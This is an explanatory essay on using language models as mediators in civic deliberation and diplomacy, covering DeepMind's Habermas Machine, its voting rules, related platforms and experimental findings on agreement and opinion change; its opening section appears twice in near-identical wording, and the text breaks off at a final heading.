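# AI systems as mediators in international deliberation: how they work, what they promise and how they can go wrong

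## What AI mediation is, and where diplomacy might use it

AI mediation is the use of a language model to help people who disagree find wording or practical steps they can all accept. The participants write down their views, the model produces a draft, and the participants accept, criticise or reject it. Researchers have tried this mostly with ordinary citizens discussing domestic policy. The United Nations and several peacebuilding groups have used related software to consult people living through wars, and some foreign ministries now give their staff language models for everyday work. There is far less evidence on whether such tools could help governments negotiate with each other, which is a newer question.

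A language model is a program that writes and analyses text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then train it further, on examples and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it can follow an instruction such as "summarise these forty letters" or "write a paragraph both of these people could sign". Earlier consultation software could not do that. Pol.is, for example, groups people by how they vote on one another's short statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that such platforms work mainly from the votes and make little use of the reasoning in what people write. (They work at Google DeepMind, which built one of the systems they discuss.) But a language model follows no fixed rule that an outsider could check, so it may summarise the same forty letters differently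 on different runs, and nobody can verify its summary by a recount, as they could with ballots.

### Deliberation, mediation and the caucus

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, listen to other people's reasons and may change their minds before anything is decided. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, list reflection, mutual justification and changed preferences as the qualities that separate it from adding up what people already want. The two can give very different results. In 2011, when the Japanese government was considering a switch to privately invested pensions, a random sample of citizens took part in a Deliberative Poll on the question, a long weekend of small-group discussion with balanced briefing material. Support for the switch was 69% before the weekend, the only figure an ordinary poll would have captured, and 29% after it.

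The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as a process in which a third party, with the consent of the sides in a conflict, assists them by "helping them to develop mutually acceptable agreements". Mediation depends heavily on this consent, which the parties may give piecemeal, starting with one issue, and can later withdraw. Mediators usually have wide freedom to propose procedures, but their freedom to make proposals on substance varies from case to case and can change over time.

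A mediator must also be impartial, which for the United Nations means running a balanced process and having no material interest in the result. An impartial mediator can still have values, and UN mediators typically have a mandate to uphold certain universal principles. UN guidance asks mediators to be open with the parties about the laws and norms that guide them. This is difficult with a language model, because it acquires its leanings in training and the people who run it may be unable to list them.

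The simplest way to mediate is to put everyone in one room, where each side can hear and answer the others. In caucus mediation, the mediator instead meets each party privately, carries ideas between them and then makes a proposal to all. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Shuttle Diplomacy in Mediation* gives a commercial example. The mediator Stephen Goldberg had to bring a company's departments to a common position before it negotiated with outsiders. He met each team member alone and learned, for instance, that the engineers cared much less about some features of the company's proposed technology than about others. He tested possible trades in private and refined the package before he called the whole team together, and by then agreement was not difficult.

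Mediators disagree about whether to meet each party privately, in what are called caucuses. Critics object that private meetings give the mediator too much influence and make the parties dependent on the mediator, while joint sessions let everyone see what is going on. The mediator David Hoffman defended the caucus in 2011 as an indispensable tool. The case for it is strongest where trust is low, because some parties will not speak openly in front of each other or cannot risk being seen to make concessions.

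Most experiments with AI mediators follow the caucus pattern, and in the best-known one the participants never spoke to each other. Tessler and colleagues see this as an advantage because people may write more frankly when they are anonymous and no opponent is watching. They also concede that the format gives participants little chance to build trust, empathy and reciprocity, which may matter more for resolving a conflict than for agreeing on a document. The old complaint about the mediator's influence seems to me to apply to AI mediators too, perhaps even more strongly.

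## What AI mediation is, and where diplomacy might use it

AI mediation is the use of a language model to help people who disagree find wording, or practical steps, that all of them can accept. The participants write what they think, the model produces a draft, and they accept, criticise or reject it. Researchers have tried this mostly with ordinary citizens discussing domestic policy. The United Nations and several peacebuilding groups have used related software to consult people living through wars, and some diplomats now use language models in their everyday work. Whether such tools could help governments negotiate with each other is a newer question, and there is far less evidence about it.

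A language model is a program that writes and analyses text on request. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then train it further on examples and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it can follow an instruction such as "summarise these forty letters" or "write a paragraph both of these people could sign". Earlier consultation software could not do that. Platforms such as Pol.is, which groups people by how they vote on one another's short statements, make little use of the reasoning in what people write, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They work at Google DeepMind, which built the system they mainly discuss. But a language model follows no fixed rule that an outsider could check. The same forty letters may yield different summaries on different runs, so nobody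 can verify a summary by repeating the process, as they could with a count of ballots.

### Deliberation, mediation and the caucus

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, listen to other people's reasons and may change their minds before they decide. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, list reflection, mutual justification and changed preferences as the qualities that separate it from adding up what people already want. The two can give very different results. In 2011, when the Japanese government was considering a switch to privately invested pensions, a random sample of citizens spent a long weekend on the question in a Deliberative Poll, with balanced information and small-group discussion. Support for the switch fell from 69% before they deliberated, which is all an ordinary poll would have measured, to 29% afterwards.

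The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as a process in which a third party assists the sides in a conflict, with their consent, by "helping them to develop mutually acceptable agreements". The sides may consent to mediation on just one issue at first, and they can withdraw consent later. Mediators usually have wide freedom to propose procedures, but their freedom to propose terms of an agreement varies from case to case.

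A mediator must also be impartial, which for the United Nations means running a balanced process and having no material interest in the result. An impartial UN mediator still typically has a mandate to uphold certain universal principles, and should be open with the parties about the laws and norms that guide the work. That openness is difficult with a language model, because it picks up its leanings in training and the people who run it may be unable to list them.

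The simplest way to mediate is to put everyone in one room, where each side can hear and answer the others. In caucus mediation, the mediator instead hears each party privately and then makes a proposal to all. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Shuttle Diplomacy in Mediation* describes how the mediator Stephen Goldberg brought the departments of one company to a common position before it negotiated with outsiders. He met each team member alone and learned, for instance, that the engineers cared less about some features of the company's proposed technology than about others. He tried out possible trades in private and refined the package before he called the whole team together, and agreement was then not difficult.

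Mediators disagree about private meetings with each party, known as caucuses. Critics object that they give the mediator too much influence and make the parties dependent, while joint sessions let everyone see what is happening. The mediator David Hoffman defended the caucus in 2011 as an indispensable tool. The case for it is strongest where trust is low, because some parties will not speak openly in front of each other or cannot risk being seen making concessions.

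In the best-known experiments with an AI mediator, the participants never dealt with each other directly, which made the process an extreme form of caucus. Tessler and colleagues see an advantage in this, since people may write more frankly when they can stay anonymous and no opponent is watching. They also concede that the format gives trust, empathy and reciprocity little chance to grow, and that these may matter more to resolving a conflict than agreeing on a text. The complaint about the mediator's influence applies to software too, perhaps more strongly. Participants who see only the finished draft can criticise it but cannot tell what the software left out, whereas two parties who suspect a human mediator of slanting messages can meet and compare what each was told.

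### Four jobs for a language model

People use the phrase "AI mediation" loosely, and it can cover at least four kinds of work.

A model can gather and sort the views of many people. In Sudan's Tagadom process, more than 6,500 citizens, including some in the diaspora, used AI-enhanced platforms to help shape the outcomes of a dialogue, according to the University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker*. The UN holds similar online consultations, called digital dialogues, in which people answer open questions and vote on each other's answers. Both are consultation rather than mediation because nobody has yet proposed terms, though a mediator may badly want the results.

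Drafting a common text is much closer to what a mediator does. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), turns individual opinions into a statement meant to express the group's common ground. In diplomacy, several states could use such a system to settle the wording of an international regulation. Tessler and colleagues call this use more speculative than the others they discuss. They add that the parties would have to agree beforehand to use AI, and might use it only for an opening phase and leave the high-stakes details to existing practice. With that agreement, this use would fit the UN definition of mediation, since a third party accepted by all sides would be offering text that each side could refuse.

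Facilitating a live discussion means keeping it going and fair, for example by summarising, asking questions or prompting quiet members. James Fishkin, the American political scientist behind the Deliberative Poll, told The Creative Process that the AI-assisted platform he built with Stanford engineers has run in about 60 countries and that organisers have also used it for global deliberation, which is the closest of these uses to diplomacy. People differ on whether facilitation counts as mediation. Tessler and colleagues call it mediation, although their paper concentrates on drafting. The United Nations lists the two separately and describes mediation as centred on helping the parties reach an agreement. In that narrower usage, facilitation is related to mediation but separate from it, because a facilitator can manage the talk without working towards any agreement. The distinction blurs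 when a group adopts the facilitator's summary as its conclusion, because the facilitator has then drafted the group's text.

An AI system that advises only one party is not mediating. According to the Ukrainian news report *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (24 Kanal, 2026), Vladimir Putin's special envoy, Kirill Dmitriev, told a Moscow conference in November 2026 that he runs draft peace deals with Ukraine through AI. He said one can ask it how to make an agreement reflect the Russian position more fully. This is advice to one side, because the other side has not consented to the system's use and sees none of its output.

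Some systems combine these jobs. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a language-model system for pre-mediation, the stage before the parties meet, which mediators often shorten or skip for lack of time and money. The system is meant to learn about the negotiators and write a report that a human mediator can use during the talks. It gathers views, as a consultation does, but as part of a mediation that a person conducts.

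The same model could do all of these jobs. They differ in who instructs the model and who sees what it writes, so evidence about one job is of little use in judging another. Citizens may like the statements a model drafts for them, but this does not show that it would advise an envoy well. If an envoy is satisfied with a model as a private adviser, the opposing delegation still has no reason to trust it.

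### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 is official negotiation between governments. Track 2 brings together unofficial people from each side, such as academics or civil society leaders, with no government participation. In track 1.5, officials join the non-governmental experts but speak in a personal capacity. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, the talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began on track 2 and finished on track 1.

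The unofficial tracks let people test ideas that an official could not voice, and USIP finds them most successful when they have some connection to formal policy. Influential participants or the official mediators can bring the results into the formal process, for instance through a confidential briefing or memo. Without such a channel, even an excellent unofficial text may have no effect on policy.

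Nearly all trials of AI mediation so far have taken place outside official diplomacy. The Habermas Machine experiments recruited members of the British public, in groups of no more than five. The Sudanese consultation involved citizens. The University of Birmingham also describes dialogues that Lisa Schirch of the University of Notre Dame has run in Israel-Palestine and Afghanistan, which are deliberative exercises in divided societies. Several of these projects are not strictly track 2 either, because a consultation of thousands has no delegations. Unlike a volunteer who endorses a draft, a government that signs one takes on obligations. Tessler and colleagues ask whether participants would still deliberate in good faith if real political stakes were present, but they leave the question open.

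### The trilemma, and why diplomats are interested

The theoretical case for AI mediation rests on what Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. He wants a democratic process to combine political equality (each voice counts the same), mass participation and real deliberation. He claims that familiar institutions can deliver any two of these, but usually at the expense of the third.

A referendum invites all voters and treats them equally, but someone with one vote among millions has little reason to spend weeks studying the question. Open meetings and online forums can combine discussion with wide access, but the people with the most time, confidence or organisation dominate. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, does well on both equality and deliberation. But it typically has between 50 and 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues, and everyone else has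 to live with conclusions they had no part in reaching.

Cost explains much of this. Someone has to moderate each small group, read what people write and condense it, so the labour grows with the number of participants. If a language model does the work, Enríquez and colleagues argue, the cost of one more participant is mostly computing, and the price of computing for a given quality of output has fallen roughly tenfold a year. Tessler and colleagues sketch a scheme in which a thousand residents would deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The model would look for common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at every level, which makes errors easier to find than in one giant summary. The proposal still needs testing at that size. Tessler and colleagues also warn that, in a large group,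 a system rewarded for broad endorsement may produce short, bland statements that commit nobody to anything.

Peace talks face a version of the problem Fishkin raised about citizens in a democracy. A group small enough to bargain leaves out most of the people who must live under the deal. The United Nations warns that a process limited to armed groups may signal that violence is rewarded, and that excluded actors may undermine the result. But the parties already in the talks usually want to control who else can join. A large consultation alongside the talks is a partial solution, since it brings in more views without adding negotiators.

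Speed is another attraction. The Habermas Machine drafts statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, and a person could not do this for a thousand opinions. Trained mediators are also scarce; *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* assumes that demand for them far exceeds supply. But Enríquez and colleagues, who favour AI in deliberation, insist that understanding an opponent and revising one's own view are slow by nature, and that software should speed up only the reading and sorting.

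A model can also translate during a discussion and simplify technical passages, so that people can take part without sharing a language or a level of schooling. Kirill Logvinov, who heads the Russian foreign ministry's department for international organisations, said that as far as Moscow knows, the UN Secretariat already uses AI for translation, meeting summaries and drafting (Verpeta, 2026, *Секретариат ООН уже использует нейросети в своей работе, рассказали в МИД РФ*). The US State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI and runs its own internal platform, StateChat, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. Although these uses are not mediation, they mean that many of the officials who might one day receive a machine-drafted compromise have already worked with the technology.

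On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that technology can support dialogue and mediation but cannot replace the human relationships and trust on which peace depends (Arcia, 2026, *ONU expresa preocupación por efectos de IA en procesos de paz*).

Three worries recur in the debate over these tools. The first is hidden bias. Language models lean towards Western cultural values and may predict people's preferences less accurately when those people write in non-standard English or another language, so a draft can favour one side without anyone intending it. The second is lost dissent. Summaries written by language models often under-represent minority views, and a text that reads like consensus may conceal an objection that later breaks the agreement. The third is manipulation, which could come from participants who misstate their views to pull the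 draft their way, from whoever operates the system, or from an outsider with the kind of faked recording that Guterres warned could derail a peace process.

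## How a model drafts and selects a group statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine combines two language models with a rule for counting votes. The first model writes many possible versions of the group statement, and the second predicts how each member would rank them. The voting rule then uses the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members also vote, but only on drafts that have won one of these simulated elections. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

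### From private opinions to a final vote

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, participants spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Each participant had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words in private. The opinions averaged 65 words and typically included a reason as well as a position.

The writing model receives the question and all the opinions and produces 16 candidate statements. It writes each one independently, and they differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The second model, a reward model, then takes one member's opinion and one candidate and returns a score that predicts how much that member would like the candidate. For five members and 16 candidates, it produces 80 scores. The program uses each member's scores to rank the candidates, runs an election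 with the five predicted rankings and keeps only the winner.

The program repeats this whole process several times to give the group a choice of statements. Participants usually see four, according to *habermas machine*, an online explainer that draws on the paper's supplementary material. The program selects those four from 64 drafts through simulated elections before participants read any of them.

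The group members then vote on the statements, rating how strongly they endorse each one and how good its argument is, and ranking them. The same counting rule picks the winner. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement, again in private. The writing model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to draft revised candidates, which go through another simulated election and another real vote. Finally, the members choose between the first winner and the revised one. They know throughout that an algorithm wrote the statements. The cycle could be repeated, but the experiments stopped after one round of critiques.

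The drafts can go beyond summary and add new proposals, which in a human mediator would amount to proposing terms. In a session on compulsory voting that *habermas machine* reproduces, the winning first statement was mainly against compulsion and suggested that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, an idea none of the participants had brought up.

### What the two models learned from

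Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind published in 2022. The writing model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the reward model has 1.4 billion.

The researchers trained the writing model on opinions and critiques from earlier sessions, paired with group statements that participants had rated highly. The data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who had discussed 1,630 questions. In each of three training rounds, new participants rated the model's latest statements, and the researchers kept those that averaged above 5 on a seven-point quality scale and trained the model further on roughly 5,000 examples. The model therefore learned mostly from its own highest-rated statements. This method improves a style efficiently, but a kind of compromise that the model never wrote had little chance of entering the training data.

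The reward model learned from rankings. Participants ranked four statements at a time, which gives six pairs, and for each pair the researchers knew which statement the person preferred. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning such comparisons into scores. If a person's scores for two statements are a and b, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

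1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Two statements with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring statement's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the model until these predictions fit the choices people made. The researchers also trained it to predict whether a person had rated a statement's quality as high or low.

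The team sorted its questions into 105 topics and kept 12 of those topics out of training to test whether the system could handle unfamiliar subjects.

### Which part does the work

Tessler and colleagues used ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. They compared the full system with three reduced versions: the trained writer without the simulated election, an untrained writer with the election, and an untrained writer alone. They report that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed.

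The predecessor of the Habermas Machine showed the same pattern. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues found that a trained model whose drafts went through a final ranking step clearly outperformed a similar model without that step. The selection step therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the prose, because a wrong prediction of a member's preferences, unlike a clumsy sentence, is not visible in the finished statement.

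Having more candidates to choose from did not clearly improve the winning statement in one test. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) varied the number of candidates from 1 to 50 in a rebuilt version of the system that used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. It measured the results by egalitarian perplexity, which uses a language model to estimate how badly a statement fits the opinion it fits worst, so lower is better. The score was 15.54 with one candidate, 15.55 with fifty, and higher than either at every number tried in between. A simpler method that took the best of N drafts scored better throughout.

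That result suggests that the benefit of the election depends on a good reward model and that generating more text is not enough to get it. I don't think it refutes the ablation tests. No human rated the statements, and the measure is based on the worst-served member, whereas the Habermas Machine's rule selects for majority support.

### How the rule counts predicted votes

An aggregation rule is a formula that turns individual ratings or rankings into one group choice. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which starts by comparing the candidate statements two at a time and counting how many members rank each one above the other. If one statement beats all the others in these comparisons, it wins.

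Sometimes no statement beats every other one head to head. Suppose nine people rank three statements, X, Y and Z. Four choose the order X, Y, Z; three choose Z, X, Y; and two choose Y, Z, X. Then X beats Y by 7 to 2, Y beats Z by 6 to 3, and Z beats X by 5 to 4, so every statement loses to another. The Schulze method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by the victory in it with the fewest votes. The chain from X to Z through Y rates 6, while Z's direct victory over X rates only 5, so X ranks above Z. X also ranks above Y, so it wins, and the method has in effect set aside the narrowest majority, Z's 5 to 4 over X.

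DeepMind's team chose this method partly for a property called independence of clones. In voting theory, clones are candidates so alike that every voter ranks them next to each other. Under a clone-independent rule, adding copies of a candidate neither helps nor hurts the position it stands for.

Simple first-choice voting lacks this property. Suppose three members of a group of five favour a compromise and two favour a harder line. The compromise should win by 3 to 2. But if the model has written it in three slightly different wordings, and each of the three members prefers a different one, the harder line wins with two first choices to one for each wording. The Schulze method avoids this because each wording of the compromise still beats the harder line by 3 to 2 when the two are compared directly. This protection matters because a language model that answers the same prompt 16 times will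 produce many near-duplicates. However, the guarantee no longer holds if an erratic prediction by the reward model ranks another statement between the near-duplicates.

### The average, the worst-off member and the majority

The 2022 system chose a statement by combining the members' predicted scores rather than rankings. Bakker and colleagues tried several formulas, ranging from the average, which they called utilitarian because it counts everyone's satisfaction equally, to a rule named after the philosopher John Rawls, which judges a statement only by the score of the member who likes it least.

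These rules can disagree with each other and with a majority ranking. Take five members who score two statements from 1 to 7.

| | Members 1–3 | Members 4–5 | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A, honest scores | 7 each | 2 each | 5.0 | 2 |
| Statement B, honest scores | 5 each | 4 each | 4.6 | 4 |
| Statement A, after exaggeration | 7 each | 1 each | 4.6 | 1 |
| Statement B, after exaggeration | 5 each | 7 each | 5.8 | 5 |

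If members score honestly, A wins on the average, 5.0 to 4.6. B wins under the worst-off rule because nobody scores it below 4. A wins under majority ranking because three members prefer it and two prefer B.

Now suppose members 4 and 5 exaggerate by giving A the lowest possible score and B the highest. The average switches from A to B, by 5.8 to 4.6. The majority ranking still picks A by 3 to 2, because those two members already preferred B and a ranking doesn't record how strongly they prefer it. Members don't enter scores in the actual system, but a member could push the predicted scores to the extremes in much the same way by writing a furious paragraph.

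Tessler and colleagues give this weakness as one argument against combining scores. They also question whether one person's strength of feeling can be compared directly with another's. The Bradley-Terry formula illustrates the second problem because it uses only the gap between a person's two scores. Adding ten points to all of member 4's predicted scores would leave every predicted comparison unchanged, but it could change who counts as the worst-off member.

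Rankings have drawbacks too. In the example, the majority ranking does not reflect that two people strongly dislike A but would have found B tolerable, or that the other three would have been fairly content with B. It also does not prevent all strategic voting, since with three or more statements a member can still gain by misreporting their order of preference.

So far the choice of formula has mattered less in experiments than in examples like this one. Bakker and colleagues report in an appendix that switching between their rules made no reliable difference. This is probably because the candidates resembled each other. When every draft is a slight variation on the same compromise, almost any rule will pick something similar. The rules lead to different choices only when the drafts include alternatives as different as A and B.

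### Building the design with current models

Chinchilla is now several generations old, and Tessler and colleagues call the reward model "relatively small and dated". They note that one could build the same design from general chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude, using instructions instead of special training. One prompt would ask the model to write several group statements based on the members' opinions. A second prompt, run once for each member, would include that member's opinion and ask the model to rank the statements as the member would. An ordinary program can then tally the rankings.

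Using a general-purpose model to predict people's rankings saves the cost of recruiting thousands of people to produce training data, but its predictions may be less accurate. *habermas machine* compares DeepMind's small reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer system. The team obtained rankings from Gemini both by asking for them directly and by inferring them from the probability Gemini assigned to each statement, given the person's opinion. Both methods did better than chance but significantly worse than the reward model. Tessler and colleagues attribute the reward model's advantage to its training on real preferences for exactly this task.

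Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well today's models would predict rankings. A builder can test this easily, because participants rank the statements they see in every session, and the builder can compare those rankings with the predicted ones. A builder could also train a current model on the questions and human feedback that DeepMind has published, and *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* suggests that a larger model with this kind of training would do better still.

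*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that runs a related design on Gemini 3 Flash, but with software agents replacing the participants for much of the time. Each user has an agent, which interviews the user and keeps a written profile. The agent can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion, propose a group statement and rank everyone's proposals. It works out its ranking from the profile and the opinion, so there is no separate reward model. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winner. Discussions have no fixed end, and when someone adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider.

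The team compared ten methods of producing a group statement, using ten discussions from the platform. Two other language models judged how well each statement represented each agent's user and rated its specificity from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (drafted policy). The platform's own method represented users best, beating a plain one-step summary in 62% of the clear-cut comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other. But its statements were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 for specificity. Statements produced by a single request to the model for something concrete scored 3.9 and 2.9.

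Low and colleagues conclude that it is hard for a group statement to be representative and specific at once, because naming an actor or a deadline gives somebody a reason to object. This is plausible, and familiar to anyone who has read a summit communiqué, but the evidence is weaker because the two judges disagreed badly about the concrete statements. On representation, one judge preferred them to the plain summary only 26% of the time and the other 87%. Replacing the Schulze method with another way of counting the same rankings changed both judges' scores only slightly, which fits the 2022 finding.

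### Where each part can fail

The writing model can offer too narrow a choice. If all 16 drafts are versions of the same statement, no selection rule can produce a different one. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original system had no special mechanism for variety beyond preventing exact repeats. The range of possible texts is practically unlimited, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) examines whether 16 independent samples from one model can represent that range.

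Simply asking a model for variety may not help. One method that Low and colleagues tested told a model to write 15 statements, each taking a different approach and appealing to a different coalition, and then had the agents rank them. This is close to the Habermas Machine in design, but the winning statements beat the plain one-step summary on representation in only 24% of comparisons according to one judge and 36% according to the other. Fifteen statements written for fifteen coalitions may include none that suits the whole group. A mediator needs a variety of compromises, and that is harder to ask a model for.

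The reward model can mispredict people's preferences, and it is more likely to do so for people whose writing differs from its training data. In the A and B example the majority is 3 to 2, so one wrong prediction can reverse the result. The real vote corrects such a mistake only if a better draft is among the four that people see. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the system could account for its uncertainty when it counts the predicted rankings, instead of using one best guess for each person. It could also ask a member a clarifying question when it is unsure, or show people their predicted rankings and let them correct errors.

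Letting people correct a system helps only if they do it. On Habermolt, only 8 of the 91 users whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion revised one. Many had reason to check theirs, because the opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were strikingly similar. In one discussion, 36 of 54 began with the same four words. Opinions written after an interview on the topic were more varied, although Low and colleagues had only 33 such opinions to compare. Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. The Habermas Machine avoids this problem because its participants write their own opinions. A builder who let a current model write them to save people time would introduce the problem.

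The rule itself is open to dispute, and better software cannot settle the dispute. Legal and political theorists ask what the process is for. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy built into the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises his argument that the system's optimisation target, training data and aggregation method each reflect a view of what deliberation should achieve. The same paper reports an objection from another critic, Volpe, that Habermas never held that discussion should be organised to produce consensus, so a machine named after him that searches for the most widely endorsed text may be designed for the wrong goal.

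DeepMind's team replies that a group statement can set out a disagreement fairly instead of expressing a single view, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. Tessler and colleagues add that a separate counting rule is at least visible and adjustable, so a group that wants to give its minority more weight can change the rule without retraining either model. A chatbot asked for a compromise has no such rule to adjust. But someone still has to choose the rule, and the choice depends on what happens to the members who are outvoted. Five citizens writing a joint opinion may be content with A, which three of them love. If members 4 and 5 are a delegation that can walk out, only B has much chance of becoming an agreement.

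## What experiments show about agreement and opinion change

People who use an AI mediator may like the text it drafts, change their minds about the issue, or reach a decision they later keep to, and any of these can happen without the others. Two neighbours might both approve a paragraph saying that parking on their street is a problem, still disagree about whose car should move, and never settle the matter. Most of the experimental evidence is about whether people like the text. There is less on whether they change their minds, and almost none on whether they keep to a decision.

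### Do people like the text?

The largest set of trials, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. DeepMind's team registered its sample sizes and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators had training in writing group statements and earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement to the machine's. The bonuses could raise their pay by about half. In each round, the other members read one statement by the mediator and one by the machine. They preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time, endorsed them more strongly and rated their quality higher.

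The machine's lead over beginners is modest. In the team's statistical model, it has a 57.5% chance of winning a comparison (95% confidence interval: 53.5% to 61.4%). The human mediators were ordinary recruits from an online research platform, and they could not hear objections and rewrite, which is a large part of what a professional does with a draft.

Criticism considerably improved the machine's drafts in the team's main trials. Across three cohorts, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, people preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one between 64% and 68% of the time, a wider margin than its lead over the human mediators. To test whether people were just favouring a text they had worked on, the team asked 245 participants to write critiques. The participants then compared statements from a version of the machine that had received the critiques with statements from a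 version that had not, and ranked the informed statements higher. Nobody has shown how well human mediators would do if they could also revise their statements in response to critiques.

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers controlled for length, but the extra words may explain some of the machine's lead in perceived quality. A panel of 155 people who had taken no part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more logical, but saw no difference in how fairly the machine and the mediators summarised the group's opinions.

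In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the researchers measured endorsement and agreement but not whether participants came to trust, respect or understand one another. The machine may have found a compromise in wording without resolving the underlying tension. He also suspects that people judge a machine's text differently from a person's, even when the words are identical, because they assume that a machine has no motives. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* identifies a shared point in such criticisms, that endorsement is not a sufficient test unless participants can also trace how the system used their contributions and contest the result.

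*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found that participants in an 879-person charity-allocation study preferred having an AI facilitator, even though it produced no significant gain in consensus.

### Do people change their minds?

DeepMind's team measured opinions separately from the statements. Each participant rated a position such as "taxes are too high" before and after the session. The researchers calculated a group agreement score, the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group of five scores 20 if it splits 3 to 2, 60 if it splits 4 to 1, and 100 if it is unanimous.

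Across the three main cohorts, the score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, the score rises by 40 points when one person switches from the minority to the majority, so the average gain equals about one such switch in every five discussions. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Participants' own accounts show that people can like a text without changing their minds. At the end of a round, they said their view had moved closer to the group's 30% of the time and had not changed 60% of the time. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. Many people evidently found that the machine had put their existing view better than they had.

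#### What caused the shift

To test whether reading other people's arguments was enough to bring the groups together, DeepMind's team had 372 more participants rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. These participants' agreement scores did not change. The team concludes that mediation reduced disagreement more than exposure to other views did.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found a similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the Habermas Machine's, so the test does not show that the mediator had to be a machine. They suggest that the caucus procedure itself may be responsible, which would mean that people move towards each other when given a good shared text, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

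The test also does not compare mediation with conversation. Participants in the comparison group read and rated paragraphs but could not question or answer the writers. They also skipped the critique stage, so they spent less effort on each question than people in the main trials.

A later experiment, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), included real discussion among 1,173 people in the United States. Groups of three discussed one of three policies by text chat, such as a work requirement for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. No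 AI took part in the group discussion.

Opinions converged in all three conditions. On a seven-point scale, the distance between the most extreme members of a group shrank by 0.37 points after the video, 0.45 after solitary writing and 0.56 after the chatbot. The decrease was statistically significant in each condition, but that alone does not show that the conditions differed from one another. Even the groups that had watched a video converged after an ordinary chat with no mediator, so AI mediation should be compared with live discussion. The Habermas Machine has not been tested against live discussion in these trials.

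Participants who used the chatbot tended to change their opinions earlier than those who watched the video, but they did not change them more overall. During the reflection stage, 30% of the chatbot group revised their rating, compared with 17% of the video group, who then moved more during the discussion. From start to finish, participants moved by an average of 0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with solitary writing and 0.79 with the video. Li and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the chatbot did not push people towards any view.

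The chatbot did improve the discussion. The researchers scored each message for how well it justified a position, respected opposing arguments and tried to build consensus, among other qualities. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the solitary writers. The first difference means that about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the middle-ranked video group. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the outset, with no sign of it in groups that already agreed.

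The same language model, Gemma 4 31B, ran the reflections and scored the discussions, so it might have scored the style of reasoning it had encouraged more highly. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and against human coding of 108 messages, and found good agreement. The increase in participants' empathy towards opponents was smaller (0.15 standard deviations compared with solitary writing), and most differences between conditions had faded by the end of the discussion.

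#### Whether convergence is the right thing to look for

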